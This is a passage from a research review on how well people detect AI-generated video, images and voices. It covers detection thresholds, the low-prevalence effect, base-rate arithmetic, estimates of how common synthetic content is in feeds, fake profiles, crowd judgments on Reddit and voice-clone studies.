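where p is the base rate, the share of synthetic items among everything a person sees. When half of the items are fake, the logarithm is 0 and so is the best threshold, which is almost exactly where the baseline group stood. When 20% are fake and d′ is 1.19, the best threshold is about 1.16. The participants' 0.48 was less than halfway there. Had they gone all the way, they would have caught only about 28% of the fakes while answering 83% of all clips correctly.

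Haste lowered sensitivity and raised the threshold slightly. The researchers set the time limit at two seconds because the median response time in the baseline version was 2.8 seconds. The limit cut the typical participant's time by less than a second, but the hit rate still fell by 8 percentage points. It would probably fall further for someone who scrolls past after half a second.

For the counting task, nine digits appeared on the video one after another, about half a second apart, and participants had to report how many were odd. The task reduced sensitivity by about as much as the two-second limit did but did not change the threshold. Because the digits lay on top of the video, participants had to keep their eyes on the picture. The experiment therefore did not imitate the distraction of a person who keeps looking away at a television or a child and so also misses part of the video.

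Compression produced by far the largest drop in sensitivity. The researchers compressed the clips well beyond what viewers normally find acceptable, which made them blurred and jagged. The hit rate fell no further than it did with two-second clips, but the false alarm rate rose from 28% to 40%. Blur can hide the seam around a swapped face, and it can also make a genuine face look wrong.

### What a warning can restore

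Viewers who have raised their threshold for calling a clip fake still see the evidence. A general warning that fakes may be present, without identifying them, could persuade these viewers to act on less evidence. If the group that saw few fakes had used the baseline threshold, its hit rate would have returned to about 73%. Among 100 clips with 20 fakes, participants would have caught three or four more fakes but also rejected about ten more genuine clips.

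A warning helps less when sensitivity has fallen, because viewers have to call more genuine clips fake to catch the same share of fakes. To catch 73% of the fakes in compressed video, participants would have had to call about 47% of the genuine clips fake. These viewers need better evidence, which could come from a sharper copy, a second viewing or a check of where the video came from. In the same project, software that exaggerates a fake's visible flaws also raised sensitivity, and majority verdicts were more reliable than individual answers in every version except the one with compressed video.

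### Several conditions at once

Someone watching a compressed clip for two seconds while half listening to a conversation faces three of these conditions at once. Josephs and colleagues suggest that the effects may stack, but they did not test the conditions together, so their results allow only a rough estimate. If the three losses of sensitivity added up, d′ would fall from 1.29 to about 0.2, which is close to guessing. If each condition removed the same proportion of the remaining sensitivity as it did alone, d′ would be about 0.45. If the losses overlapped completely, so that only the largest counted, d′ would be about 0.7.

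At the threshold of 0.48 that participants adopted when fakes were rare, these possibilities imply results ranging from a 35% hit rate with a 28% false alarm rate to a 45% hit rate with a 20% false alarm rate. The uncertainty therefore affects estimates of how well people distinguish fake videos from real ones more than estimates of how many fakes they catch.

The effects of these conditions may overlap. If compression has already erased the flaw that a longer look would have revealed, shortening the clip doesn't reduce detection any further. But the conditions could also make each other worse, because a distracted viewer can't make up for a short clip by concentrating on it. To find out, an experiment would have to test the conditions separately and together on the same videos.

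Ordinary browsing adds difficulties that the experiment left out, such as the page moving as people scroll and the text and pictures around a video. The clips also lacked sound, a source of evidence that helped viewers of the presidential deepfakes. Every participant was looking for fakes from the start. The hit rate would be lower still among people who aren't, because they either need stronger evidence to call a video fake or never consider whether it is, as the previous section described.

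### The low-prevalence effect

The result for rare fakes matches the low-prevalence effect, a well-known finding from research on visual search (looking for a target among other items). People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Radiologists and airport baggage screeners worry about this effect because the things they look for turn up in far fewer than 1% of cases. In laboratory searches, making targets rare can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%.

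Caruso, Fox and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026). The tasks ranged from finding a letter T among Ls to finding weapons in simulated luggage. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was on average 1.8 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14) than when about half of the trials contained a target. Sensitivity did not change reliably. The deepfake experiment shows the same pattern, with participants' threshold rising by 1.66 standard deviations.

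The average of 1.8 may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for the analysis. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Training does not seem to protect people, since the analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

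Checking whether a person matches the photograph on their identity card is a closer parallel to detecting deepfakes. *You shall not pass* reports three experiments in which participants compared pairs of faces, with mismatches at three levels of frequency. Participants were more likely to miss a mismatch when mismatches were rare, which the paper also attributes to a shift in threshold.

### When fewer fakes led to more suspicion

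An experiment by Groh and colleagues found the opposite, that people called speeches fake more readily when few of them were. The researchers asked 1,006 people whether 20 of the presidential speeches described in the previous section, in the same four formats, were real or fake. One group's 20 speeches included 4 fakes and the other's included 16. The group with 16 fakes was 5.8 percentage points less likely to recognize a fabricated speech and 7.2 points more likely to accept a genuine one.

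Feedback could explain the conflict. Participants in the browsing experiment learned after each of up to 100 clips whether they had been right, while Groh's participants got no feedback until the end and weren't told how many fakes to expect. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the threshold shifted almost one standard deviation more in experiments that gave feedback after every answer than in experiments that gave none.

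Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, directly tested the effect of feedback. People with no medical training judged whether images of white blood cells showed blast cells, which are often a sign of leukemia. The share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% during the test. With feedback, participants' threshold rose after the drop. Among those who did the version without feedback second, the threshold in that version barely changed, from 0.89 to 0.91. Experts also showed little or no low-prevalence effect without feedback.

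Lyu and colleagues explain that feedback reveals the base rate. A person who keeps answering "no" and hearing that this is correct soon learns that targets are rare. Without feedback, the same person can't tell whether targets are rare or whether they are missing them. Some people then loosen their definition of a target. In one experiment, participants had to say whether dots were blue, and as blue dots became rarer, they began to call purplish dots blue. This shift, called prevalence-induced concept change, is less dependable than the low-prevalence effect. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions. Leaving out feedback removed the low-prevalence effect, but the slight shift in the other direction was not statistically significant.

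Something similar may have happened with the speeches. A person who has accepted nearly every speech as genuine might wonder whether they are being too trusting, and treat the next odd phrase as a sign of fabrication. Groh and colleagues suggest instead that people don't expect most of what they see to be fake, so they hesitate to call it fake even when most of it is. Both explanations depend on participants not knowing the true proportion of fakes.

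Feedback is still only a likely explanation, because the experiments differ in other ways. One used silent clips of unknown people and compared base rates of 20% and 50%. The other used speeches by presidents, on average a quarter of them without picture or sound, and compared base rates of 20% and 80%. Groh's participants also had only 20 items from which to get a sense of the rate. To measure how much of the difference comes from feedback, an experiment could use the same deepfakes throughout and give feedback to half of the participants in each base-rate group.

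In daily life, viewers rarely learn whether they judged a video correctly, so the fall in hits from 73% to 55% may overstate what rarity alone does to them. But people can also expect something to be rare before they start looking. Lyu and colleagues cite studies in which medical experts showed the low-prevalence effect without feedback, probably because they knew from practice how rare the disease was. A viewer who assumes videos are real similarly expects fakes to be rare, and reports of convincing AI videos could change that expectation even if the videos the viewer sees stay the same.

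### Ten fakes in a thousand videos

The base rate also affects how often a suspicion is right. Suppose someone watches 1,000 videos, of which 10 are fake. The rates for the presidential videos suggest that the viewer will suspect 32.4% of the fakes and 6% of the genuine videos if nobody asks about authenticity, and 72% and 14% if somebody does.

| | Fakes caught, out of 10 | Genuine videos suspected, out of 990 | Share of suspicions that are right |
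|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks | 3 | 59 | 5% |
| Somebody asks | 7 | 139 | 5% |

Asking viewers more than doubles the number of fakes they catch, but for each extra fake caught, they also wrongly suspect 20 more genuine videos. Counting both missed fakes and false alarms, a viewer makes 66 mistakes when not asked and about 141 when asked, compared with 10 for someone who believes every video is genuine.

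If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, the share of suspicions that are right is

pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The share of suspicions that are correct depends on the ratio of the hit rate (H) to the false-alarm rate (F). Asking the question barely changes that share because the ratio is 5.4 without the question and 5.1 with it. If 1% of videos are fake, H would have to be more than 99 times F for suspicion to be right more often than wrong. With the present ratios, about 16% of videos would have to be fake for that to happen.

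These figures assume that the rates from one set of political videos apply elsewhere. Participants had to write about every item, which may have led them to voice more doubts than they would at home. If people browsing normally suspected only 1% of genuine videos and still caught 32.4% of the fakes, a quarter of their suspicions would be right. Hit and false alarm rates can also change with the share of fakes, as they did in the browsing experiment. If 20% of the items were fake, the baseline group's rates would make 39% of "fake" answers correct. The group that actually saw 20% fakes became more cautious, and 46% of its "fake" answers were correct.

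Counting mistakes also gives them all equal weight. By the formula for the best threshold, a prompted viewer with a d′ of 1.66 would make the fewest mistakes at a base rate of 1% with a threshold of about 2.8, and would then catch about 3% of the fakes. That may be acceptable for holiday videos. A much lower threshold makes sense for a video in which an employer appears to ask for a bank transfer, because a false alarm leads only to a phone call, while a miss could lose a great deal of money.

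### How common synthetic media are in feeds

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 of the synthetic share of what people see online range from about 5% to 59%, depending on the platform and what the researchers counted. The highest comes from Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened a new TikTok account in 2026 and classed 294 of the first 500 videos as "AI slop", a term for low-quality AI-generated material. In an earlier test with a new YouTube account, it classed 104 of the first 500 Shorts (21%) as slop.

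A new account shows what a platform offers before it knows a user's tastes, which can greatly change what it offers. *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (The Star, 2026) reports that New York Times reporters played a video from the children's channel CoComelon, then scrolled through YouTube Shorts for 15 minutes, and more than 40% of the videos they saw appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. This was a single session, and the reporters judged the videos partly by eye, which is a weak method if the best synthetic videos look real.

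Ye, Mehta and colleagues used a random sample in *Measuring and Evaluating AI-Generated Content on TikTok* to study how common AI-generated videos are. Random samples avoid dependence on a single account, but a random sample of uploads gives a video with ten views the same weight as one with ten million, so it is a better measure of what people post than of what they watch.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports an audit of search results in Spain, Germany and Poland that found synthetic imagery in about 25% of the top results on TikTok and 4.9% of those on Instagram. More than 80% of that imagery had a photorealistic style, so people could mistake most of it for camera footage.

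For posts, the largest count comes from the detection company GPTZero, whose browser extension scans users' feeds. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that the extension flagged 18% of the posts it scanned between July and October 2026 as AI. The share was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube. People who install such a tool may not have typical feeds, and GPTZero has a commercial interest in the subject. Earlier research cited in *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) put the AI-generated share of Reddit posts at about 2.5% between January 2022 and July 2024. The share has probably grown since, but we can't tell by how much because the two figures come from different detectors.

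The base-rate arithmetic that applies to human viewers also applies to software that counts synthetic items. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to examine posts on X about the 2024 US presidential election and found that about 12% of the images were AI-generated. For this kind of labeling, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites a false positive rate of 6.5% and a false negative rate of 1.6%. The description doesn't make clear whether 6.5% is the share of genuine images labeled as AI or the share of AI-labeled images that were genuine. Under the first reading, the true share of AI images would be only about 6%, while under the second, the 12% estimate hardly changes.

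The same analysis of X found that 10% of the users who spread AI images accounted for 80% of those images. A person who follows several of these users may see many AI images, while someone else may see almost none. The average share of AI images on a platform is therefore a poor guide to the right threshold for an individual viewer's feed.

Official records do not yet show how common synthetic media are. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public database, which held about 153 million entries on synthetic media by late April 2026. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) cautions that these entries do not measure prevalence. They record what platforms acted on, and a platform that moderates more will report more.

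Unprompted suspicions would be right more often at the higher estimates of how common synthetic video is. If 21% of videos are synthetic, as in Kapwing's YouTube count, about 59% of these suspicions would be right at the rates for the presidential videos. If the synthetic share is TikTok's 59%, 89% of suspicions would be right, but about half of the videos that the viewer did not suspect would also be synthetic. Viewers may do better than this because much of this material is probably easier to recognize than a deepfake of a president.

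Most synthetic media is also not meant to pass as evidence of a real event, and the share that is meant to deceive is harder to establish. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found AI-generated images or video in 24% of the misleading posts it sampled on TikTok, 19% on YouTube and 7% on Facebook, but these are shares of misinformation, not of everything people see. Groh and colleagues cite estimates that false news of all kinds makes up a fraction of a percent of news. A viewer who has just seen several AI-generated cat videos may therefore be right to expect another, but that is not a good reason to expect a politician's speech in the same feed to be fake.

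## What viewers and commenters notice about AI-generated images in a feed

A still image gives viewers less evidence than a video because it has no voice, lip movements or flicker between frames. Any visible sign of AI has to be in a single picture, often in a small part of it, and someone scrolling past has to look at that part and realize that something is wrong. In a real feed, other people may have looked more closely and left a comment that helps. Most laboratory tests don't include such comments.

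### Looking at an edit and recognizing it

In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) measured looking and recognizing separately. Software replaced one object in each of 60 ordinary photographs. The new object covered either 5–10% or 25–40% of the picture, and it either suited the scene or didn't. In a photograph of a dog and a bed, for example, the software replaced the dog with a cat or a toaster, and the bed with a leather ottoman or a surfboard. The software redid any edit in which an AI model found visible rendering faults, so that the toaster would look out of place but not badly drawn.

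Deng showed 59 people either the original or an edited version of each picture and asked whether AI had modified it. Webcams recorded roughly where they looked. Participants spent 15.5% of their viewing time on small edits and 59.5% on large ones. Objects that didn't suit the scene drew no more attention than objects that did, but they roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. They also nearly halved the odds that someone who looked at the edit would still miss it.

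Recognizing an edit seems to have been harder than finding it. Participants looked at the edited area in 1,381 of the 1,704 trials with a modified picture (81%), but gave the right answer in only 841 (49%). So in at least 540 trials, they looked at the edit and still called the picture unmodified. Psychologists call this a look-but-fail-to-see error. Some of these looks may be measurement error, because a webcam can easily record a glance beside an object as a glance at it.

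Deng concludes that the size of an edit determines whether people look at it, and its plausibility determines whether they recognize it. The evidence about size is weaker, because even someone looking at random would spend more time on a larger area. Deng corrected for this by dividing the share of viewing time spent on the edit by the share of the picture it covered, and found that small edits attracted more attention for their size than large ones. But an edit that fills a third of the picture can score at most 3, while one that fills a twelfth can score up to 12, so the measure favors small edits. The effect of plausibility doesn't depend on this correction.

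Deng also trained a model to generate the path a person's eyes would take across an edited picture. Its predictions of how much viewers would explore the edited area correlated with their real behavior at r = 0.77 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Much of that correlation came from the difference between large and small edits. Within each of the four kinds of edit, the correlation was only 0.44 to 0.63.

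A harder test was to predict how often people would look at an edit and fail to recognize it. A simple formula that used only the edit's size and plausibility reached r = 0.48. The eye-movement model reached 0.55, or 0.52 without information about plausibility. The formula therefore explains 23% of the variation (r²) and the model 27–30%, so the model predicts these errors only slightly better. Deng does not compare the model with the formula on predicting attention, where the correlations were higher.

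### Seeing the gist of a scene

Deng's participants were searching for edits. Robbins (2025), in *Cognitive psychologist explains why AI images fool so many people*, describes what probably happens when people aren't looking for them. Visual attention works like a zoom lens that can take in a whole scene or focus on a fine detail, but focusing takes effort. People who are scrolling take in the gist, such as a cozy tiny house in the woods, and move on. Robbins's feed filled with AI-generated tiny houses that had staircases to nowhere and sinks inside sinks, but commenters admired the design and rarely mentioned the errors.

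Robbins compares such errors to the person in a gorilla suit in a well-known psychology experiment. About half the participants don't notice the person walk through while they are counting basketball passes. Expectations can also make viewers more likely to accept an image. A basketball fan may accept a picture of an impossible shot because it matches the excitement of the game.

If people mostly see the gist, some impossible details should be much easier to miss than others. A toaster where a dog should be looks odd as soon as the viewer identifies it. A staircase that leads to a wall still seems to belong in a house, so only viewers who follow it upward will notice the problem. The balloon and burning stick example in an earlier section fits this account, since people who were just watching looked at the main event and not at the stick that became two.

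Robbins applies general research on attention, though, and did not test people on AI images in a feed. Comments also can't show whether people missed the staircase or saw it and didn't care. Robbins suspects both happen. Someone collecting kitchen ideas, for example, may have no reason to mind that the kitchen isn't real.

### Tests that resemble a feed

*As Good as a Coin Toss* reports a detection test designed to be closer to everyday browsing. Its 1,276 participants saw items in a format modeled on an online news feed. The items covered subjects people typically post, including animals, food, landscapes and faces, and the synthetic ones came from publicly available tools. But the mock feed had no captions, likes, shares or comments, and participants could not look up where an item came from. They also knew to look for synthetic media, because their task was to classify each item as synthetic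 or authentic.

| Type of item | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Images | 49.4% |
| Video without sound | 50.7% |
| Audio | 53.7% |
| Video with sound | 54.5% |
| All items | 51.2% |

Participants recognized 64.6% of the authentic items and 38.8% of those with synthetic content. Their ability to tell the two apart was close to guessing (d′ of about 0.09), and they leaned toward answering "real" (c of about 0.33) even though they were looking for fakes. Among images, they did worst on human faces (46.6%) and best on landscapes (54.7%). People who said they were highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, and those who had never heard of it scored 51.1%.

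Sound improved accuracy slightly, from 50.7% to 55.9%, on 30 clips shown both with and without it. Many platforms mute videos by default, so viewers start without the evidence that sound provides.

The paper suggests that accuracy on audio and video was lower than in most earlier studies because the test resembled a feed. More convincing fakes could also explain the lower scores, and the study can't separate the two explanations because no group judged the same items in an ordinary laboratory layout.

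People did hardly better in a web game that didn't imitate a feed. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 users sort portraits and other pictures of people into real and AI-generated, 20 at a time. They averaged 54% and took 7.3 seconds per image. They labeled 52% of the AI images as AI, but also 44% of the real photographs, which gives a d′ of about 0.19.

Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, using the image generator Midjourney to make several versions from each real photograph's caption and keeping the most realistic. Accuracy on individual images still ranged from 26% to 87%. The players were volunteers who mostly found the game through Pavão's own contacts and social media, so they were probably more familiar with AI than the general public. The 54% figure therefore estimates how well such people do on hard cases, and is weak evidence of how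 well people detect the average AI image in a feed.

Quick answers in the game were close to chance, and accuracy rose with viewing time. Pavão argues that people would do even worse when scrolling, because they look at most images for a fraction of a second. But the slower players may have been more careful or more interested, so the extra time may not be what made them more accurate.

### When the decision is about the account

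People often see AI-generated faces in small profile photos while deciding whether to trust the account holder. In *DeepPhish*, Mink, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 286 people to imagine being project managers at a company that had just merged with another. Each participant received three LinkedIn connection requests from supposed new colleagues, rated how trustworthy the senders seemed, explained the ratings, and accepted or ignored each request.

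One of the three profiles had a real photo and a consistent résumé based on real ones. The other two each had a flaw typical of AI generation, which could be a StyleGAN2 face with visible distortions, a face that looked too young for the person's career, clumsy and repetitive text, or a summary that contradicted the list of jobs. A third of the participants heard nothing about fake profiles, a third were told that AI might have generated some of them, and a third were told this and also trained on what to look for.

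Participants who had received no warning or training accepted 90% of the consistent profiles and between 79% and 85% of the flawed ones, depending on the flaw, so the flaws lowered acceptance by at most about 11 percentage points. Warnings and training lowered it more, but 43% of participants still accepted the request under the most damaging combination of flaw and warning.

Most people based their judgments on parts of the profile other than the photo. Across all groups, 56% of explanations mentioned the list of past jobs, and only 18% mentioned the photo. A list of jobs is easy to fabricate without visible errors. Only 12% of participants who had heard nothing about fakes enlarged the photo, compared with 40% of those who received training.

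When people noticed a distorted face, their interpretation depended on what the researchers had told them. One participant who had received no warning wrote, "Are they wearing a hat? I cannot tell." A participant who knew about AI profiles wrote of another picture that "the hair is very weird and seems AI like". Both noticed something strange, but only the second connected it with AI. In Deng's experiment, noticing an oddity was hard to separate from connecting it with AI, because the question about AI modification had already suggested that explanation.

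| Flaw in the profile | Responses that mentioned it, all groups |
|---|---|
| Distorted photo | 21% |
| Summary that contradicts the job history | 19% |
| Clumsy or repetitive text | 13% |
| Face too young for the career | One response |

Clumsy text was the hardest sign to interpret. Even participants with training often put it down to poor writing, which could also explain it in a real colleague's profile. Visual flaws such as a melted earring are harder to explain innocently. Warnings also led a few people to see signs of AI in real photographs. One mistook another person's shoulder at the edge of a picture for an impossible body part, and another became suspicious of a glint on a tooth. Such remarks appeared in 14 of the 572 responses about profiles with real photos.

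The acceptance rates overstate how many people the fakes convinced. Mink and colleagues found that social pressure affected the decision, so someone might accept a doubtful request to avoid offending a new coworker. But participants had to study each profile and explain their ratings, so they probably looked more carefully than most people do at a real request.

A profile can also make its posts more convincing. Ruffin, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Does It Matter Who Said It?*, showed 417 people three false tweets about COVID-19. Participants rated each tweet's accuracy from 1 to 5, first alone and then beside the profile of its supposed author. They also said whether they would like, share or reply to it. They judged whether the profiles were fake only after answering these questions, on a scale from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely real).

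| Supposed author | Tweet's accuracy rating, alone and with profile | Would engage, alone and with profile | How real the profile seemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist with an AI-generated face | 2.47, then 2.57 | 14%, then 17% | 3.36 |
| Health organization with a logo | 2.48, then 2.76 | 11%, then 19% | 2.94 |
| Bare account with no photo | 2.43, then 1.94 | 13%, then 10% | 2.19 |

The journalist seemed the most real of the three but had only a small effect on belief in the tweet, smaller than that of the invented health organization. When asked what had influenced them about the journalist, 77% of participants chose the biography and 40% the photo. No journalist had a real photo and no profile was genuine, so the experiment cannot show how much the synthetic face contributed or whether a stock photograph would have worked just as well.

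Ruffin and colleagues found that 54 of the 417 participants engaged with a tweet they had rated inaccurate. They most often said they wanted more information or wanted to correct the claim. Some liked a tweet only to save it for checking later. Likes and replies are therefore poor evidence that people believe what they see, and the same caution applies to the very large counts under AI images on Facebook.

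### Comments under AI images on Facebook

*How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examined 120 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Half the Pages had more than 71,000 followers. One of the images, a kitchen with slightly misshapen stove knobs, received 40 million views in the third quarter of 2023.

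Many captions asked for sympathy or praise. Images of elderly people beside carvings carried the caption "Made it with my own hands", and commenters congratulated them. Other commenters congratulated an AI-generated child on an AI-generated painting. The same caption appeared under an image of Jesus as a crab, worshiped by other crabs. That post drew 209,000 reactions, comments and shares, and some commenters pointed out how absurd it was.

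Most comments did not address whether the images were artificial. A minority of users recognized the images as AI-generated and tried to warn others, some with ready-made "scam alert" graphics. On a Page that once belonged to a shop in Maryland, older reviews praised the shop, while recent ones complained that the content was fake or made with AI.

DiResta and Goldstein conclude that many users did not realize the images were synthetic. They read the comments without counting them, so the study does not show how common suspicion was. The way they found Pages probably also made suspicion look more common than it is. They found some Pages because users had already called them out, and they identified AI images partly by obvious mistakes, such as a figure with three hands. Both users and researchers would have missed more realistic images from more careful Pages.

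The praise is also hard to interpret. Some Page operators used batches of fake followers to talk with viewers in the comments, so some of the apparent admirers may not have been real people. Many users of the Sora app doubt that the other commenters are human, according to *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*. One wrote, "I'm convinced all of these comments are bots."

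Posts from Pages that people did not follow also rose from 8% of what they saw in their Facebook feeds in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. A follower might know that a Page posts AI-generated images of log cabins every day, but someone who sees just one of them among family photos and local news does not have that clue.

### Can a crowd do better?

A group of viewers may catch fakes that individuals miss. Josephs and colleagues tested this by taking the majority answer for each video in their browsing experiments. In the baseline version, the majority judged 84% of the videos correctly, compared with 73% for the average individual. The majority's accuracy was 82% when fakes were rare, 82% when clips lasted two seconds and 80% when viewers had to count digits. It fell to 72% for compressed video, still above the individual average of 63%.

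Majorities help because different people make different mistakes. If 15 people judged a video independently and each had a 73% chance of being right, their majority would be right about 97% of the time. The real figure is only 84% because people make many of the same mistakes. A very good fake fools most viewers, and a genuine face with an odd expression can look wrong to most of them. Compression also removes the same evidence for everybody, so adding more viewers doesn't make up for the loss.

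The method also depends on asking everyone to judge. In the experiment on presidential speeches, people who had not been asked about authenticity voiced suspicion of 32.4% of the fake videos. If 15 such viewers watched one fake independently, a majority would voice suspicion only about 8% of the time, so pooling their opinions would make detection worse than relying on a single viewer.

A single warning in the comments may be enough to alert later viewers, even if most viewers suspect nothing. At the same rates, at least one of the 15 would suspect a fake video 99.7% of the time. But with a false alarm rate of 6%, at least one would also suspect a genuine video about 60% of the time. A lone "this is AI" comment is therefore weak evidence unless the commenter gives a reason that others can check. These figures assume that every viewer who suspects a fake posts a comment saying so, and in practice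 very few do.

Elmas (2026) studied the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*. Members of the forum submit images, videos and audio clips and discuss whether AI made them. In posts marked "GUESS", the submitter already knows the answer and sends it privately to a bot. After 12 hours, the bot publishes the answer and a score for how strongly the comments leaned toward AI.

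The forum was right about 72.3% of the 285 posts that had both an answer and a score. It recognized 95 of 119 AI items (80%) but also called 55 of 166 real items AI (33%). These rates give a d′ of about 1.27 and a c of about −0.20. The negative c means that members were more ready to say "AI" than "real". The viewers who wrote unprompted about presidential speeches had a c of about 1 and rarely called anything fake.

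This readiness grew over the year the study covers. The odds that the forum would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month. Its recognition of AI items rose at a similar rate, though that trend fell just short of statistical significance, and overall accuracy did not change reliably. This pattern fits a falling threshold for calling something AI, with no improvement in telling AI items from real ones. Elmas notes that better generators or a change in what people submitted could also have contributed.

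Of 10,745 comments that gave reasons, 70.5% named a visible or audible detail, such as a strange hand or an impossible background. Only 3.9% cited an outside source, such as an earlier copy of the picture found with a reverse image search. Commenters who cited a source, expert knowledge of the subject or specific knowledge of AI concluded "real" more often than commenters in general did. They often seem to have used what they knew to defend genuine pictures that others had called fake.

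Sources appeared in 20.6% of the bot's summaries of whole discussions, a larger share than in individual comments. Part of this increase is because a thread with many comments has more chances to include a source. But arguments about whether a scene was plausible hardly became more common, appearing in 20.7% of comments and 22.7% of summaries. One person who finds the original photograph can settle a discussion for everyone else, while remarks about lighting cannot, however many there are. A convincing but mistaken source could also mislead the whole thread.

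More discussion did not always help. When four or more people gave reasons, their majority was right on 85% of 27 posts, but when exactly three did, it was right on only 45% of 20 posts. These samples are too small to show how many commenters are needed for a reliable majority.

An ordinary feed lacks almost everything that makes this possible. People visit r/RealOrAI to look for AI, and in every post the submitter asks them whether the item is AI-generated. The rules require anyone who says "AI" to explain why, and members have 12 hours to enlarge the picture and read each other's arguments. About 42% of the tested items were synthetic, so members who suspected a fake were right far more often than they would be in a feed with few fakes. Other features of the forum make the task harder. Submitters choose items to challenge the others, moderators remove submissions that are too easy, and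 a ban on spoilers discourages members from posting the original source. The 72.3% could therefore understate how well a determined group can judge an ordinary picture, but it is weak evidence about the people who congratulated the wood-carvers on Facebook, where nobody had asked whether the carvings were real.

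## Synthetic voices in calls, broadcasts and recordings

People can enlarge a picture in a feed, argue about it and look for the original while it stays on the screen. They can't do this with a voice on the telephone, because the caller expects a reply within a second or two. Audio alone also arouses little suspicion, as the unprompted experiment with presidential speeches showed.

Someone who answers a call may have to work out whether the voice is human, whether it belongs to the person the caller claims to be, and whether to do what the caller asks. Studies often mix these questions, although their answers can differ. A pharmacy's automated reminder is plainly synthetic, but it comes from the pharmacy and is worth following. A con artist can pose as a bank clerk using his own human voice. A patient who has lost the ability to speak may call using a voice clone, a synthetic copy of their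 own voice made from recordings, and still be who they say they are.

### Whether the voice sounds human

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested the first two questions separately with the same voices. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to fake a call in January 2024 in which Joe Biden's cloned voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote. In the naturalness test, 300 people classified short clips, half of them cloned, as real or AI-generated. They correctly classified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

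Listeners did better in an earlier test. By the same account, Warren and colleagues found 73% accuracy in a large 2024 study, "Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb". Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* that the 2024 test's clips came from collections of fakes dating from 2021, and that accuracy varied by up to 20% with the method of synthesis. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, cite Warren's work as evidence that listeners rely on robotic intonation and odd pauses or breathing to spot fakes, cues that modern systems no longer reliably produce.

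Barrington's listeners most often mentioned inflection, breathing and background noise as cues. Background noise had no significant effect on their accuracy, but longer clips and unscripted speech improved it. Six recordings were identified correctly by everyone who heard them. All six were of real people, mostly speaking off the cuff, with audible "ums" and mouth clicks. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking.

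That advice may depend on a weakness of these clones. The clones of unscripted speech were generated from transcripts made by speech-recognition software, which often leaves out hesitations. The real speakers may have stood out because they hesitated, and a scammer can add hesitations to a clone's script.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, wrote four openings for scam calls, each with an "uh" or "um", and had two AI voices and two American men deliver them, once calmly and once urgently. The 22 participants heard all 16 clips and labelled each one AI, human or uncertain. Many treated filler words and hesitations as proof of a human speaker, including one who explained, "He faltered in the speech at least once." This cue could not have helped anyone, because the AI and human versions used the same words.

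Participants could not tell the AI voices from the human ones; Bhatti and colleagues calculated a sensitivity (d′) of about zero. Participants labelled 37.5% of the clips correctly, which the researchers describe as reliably worse than guessing. But d′ is a better summary than this score, because the researchers counted "uncertain" as a wrong answer. People who chose "uncertain" a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise would also have scored 37.5%.

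The sample is too small to say how well people in general detect AI callers. The statistical test treats the 352 answers as independent, although they came from 22 people judging the same four speakers. If one of the two men read stiffly, that alone could explain many of the cases where people called a human clip AI. The experiment does show that a commercial voice without special editing can pass as human to many listeners, and it records the reasons they gave.

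Detection also depends on the kind of synthetic voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) mixed recordings of 40 real people with either 40 clones of those people or 40 generic voices that ElevenLabs had generated without copying anyone. Separate groups of 50 British listeners judged each mixture. They could often recognize the generic voices as synthetic, but not the clones.

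Crowd React Media, a commercial research firm, surveyed 1,326 weekly radio listeners aged 18 to 45 in May and June 2026. Radio Ink, in *Study: Majority of Radio Listeners Unbothered By AI Voices On-Air*, reports that half heard a professional voice actor read a station promotion and a Mother's Day reminder, while the other half heard AI versions. Nobody told them which they were hearing. Of those who heard the actor, 59% identified the voice as human, compared with 55% of those who heard the AI voice.

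| Synthetic voices tested | Synthetic voices called AI | Human voices called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones (Barrington and colleagues) | 61% | 33% | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Generic voices (Lavan and colleagues) | 59% | 19% | 1.30 | 0.38 |
| Clones (Lavan and colleagues) | 42% | 38% | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Radio announcements (Crowd React Media) | 45% | 41% | 0.10 | 0.18 |

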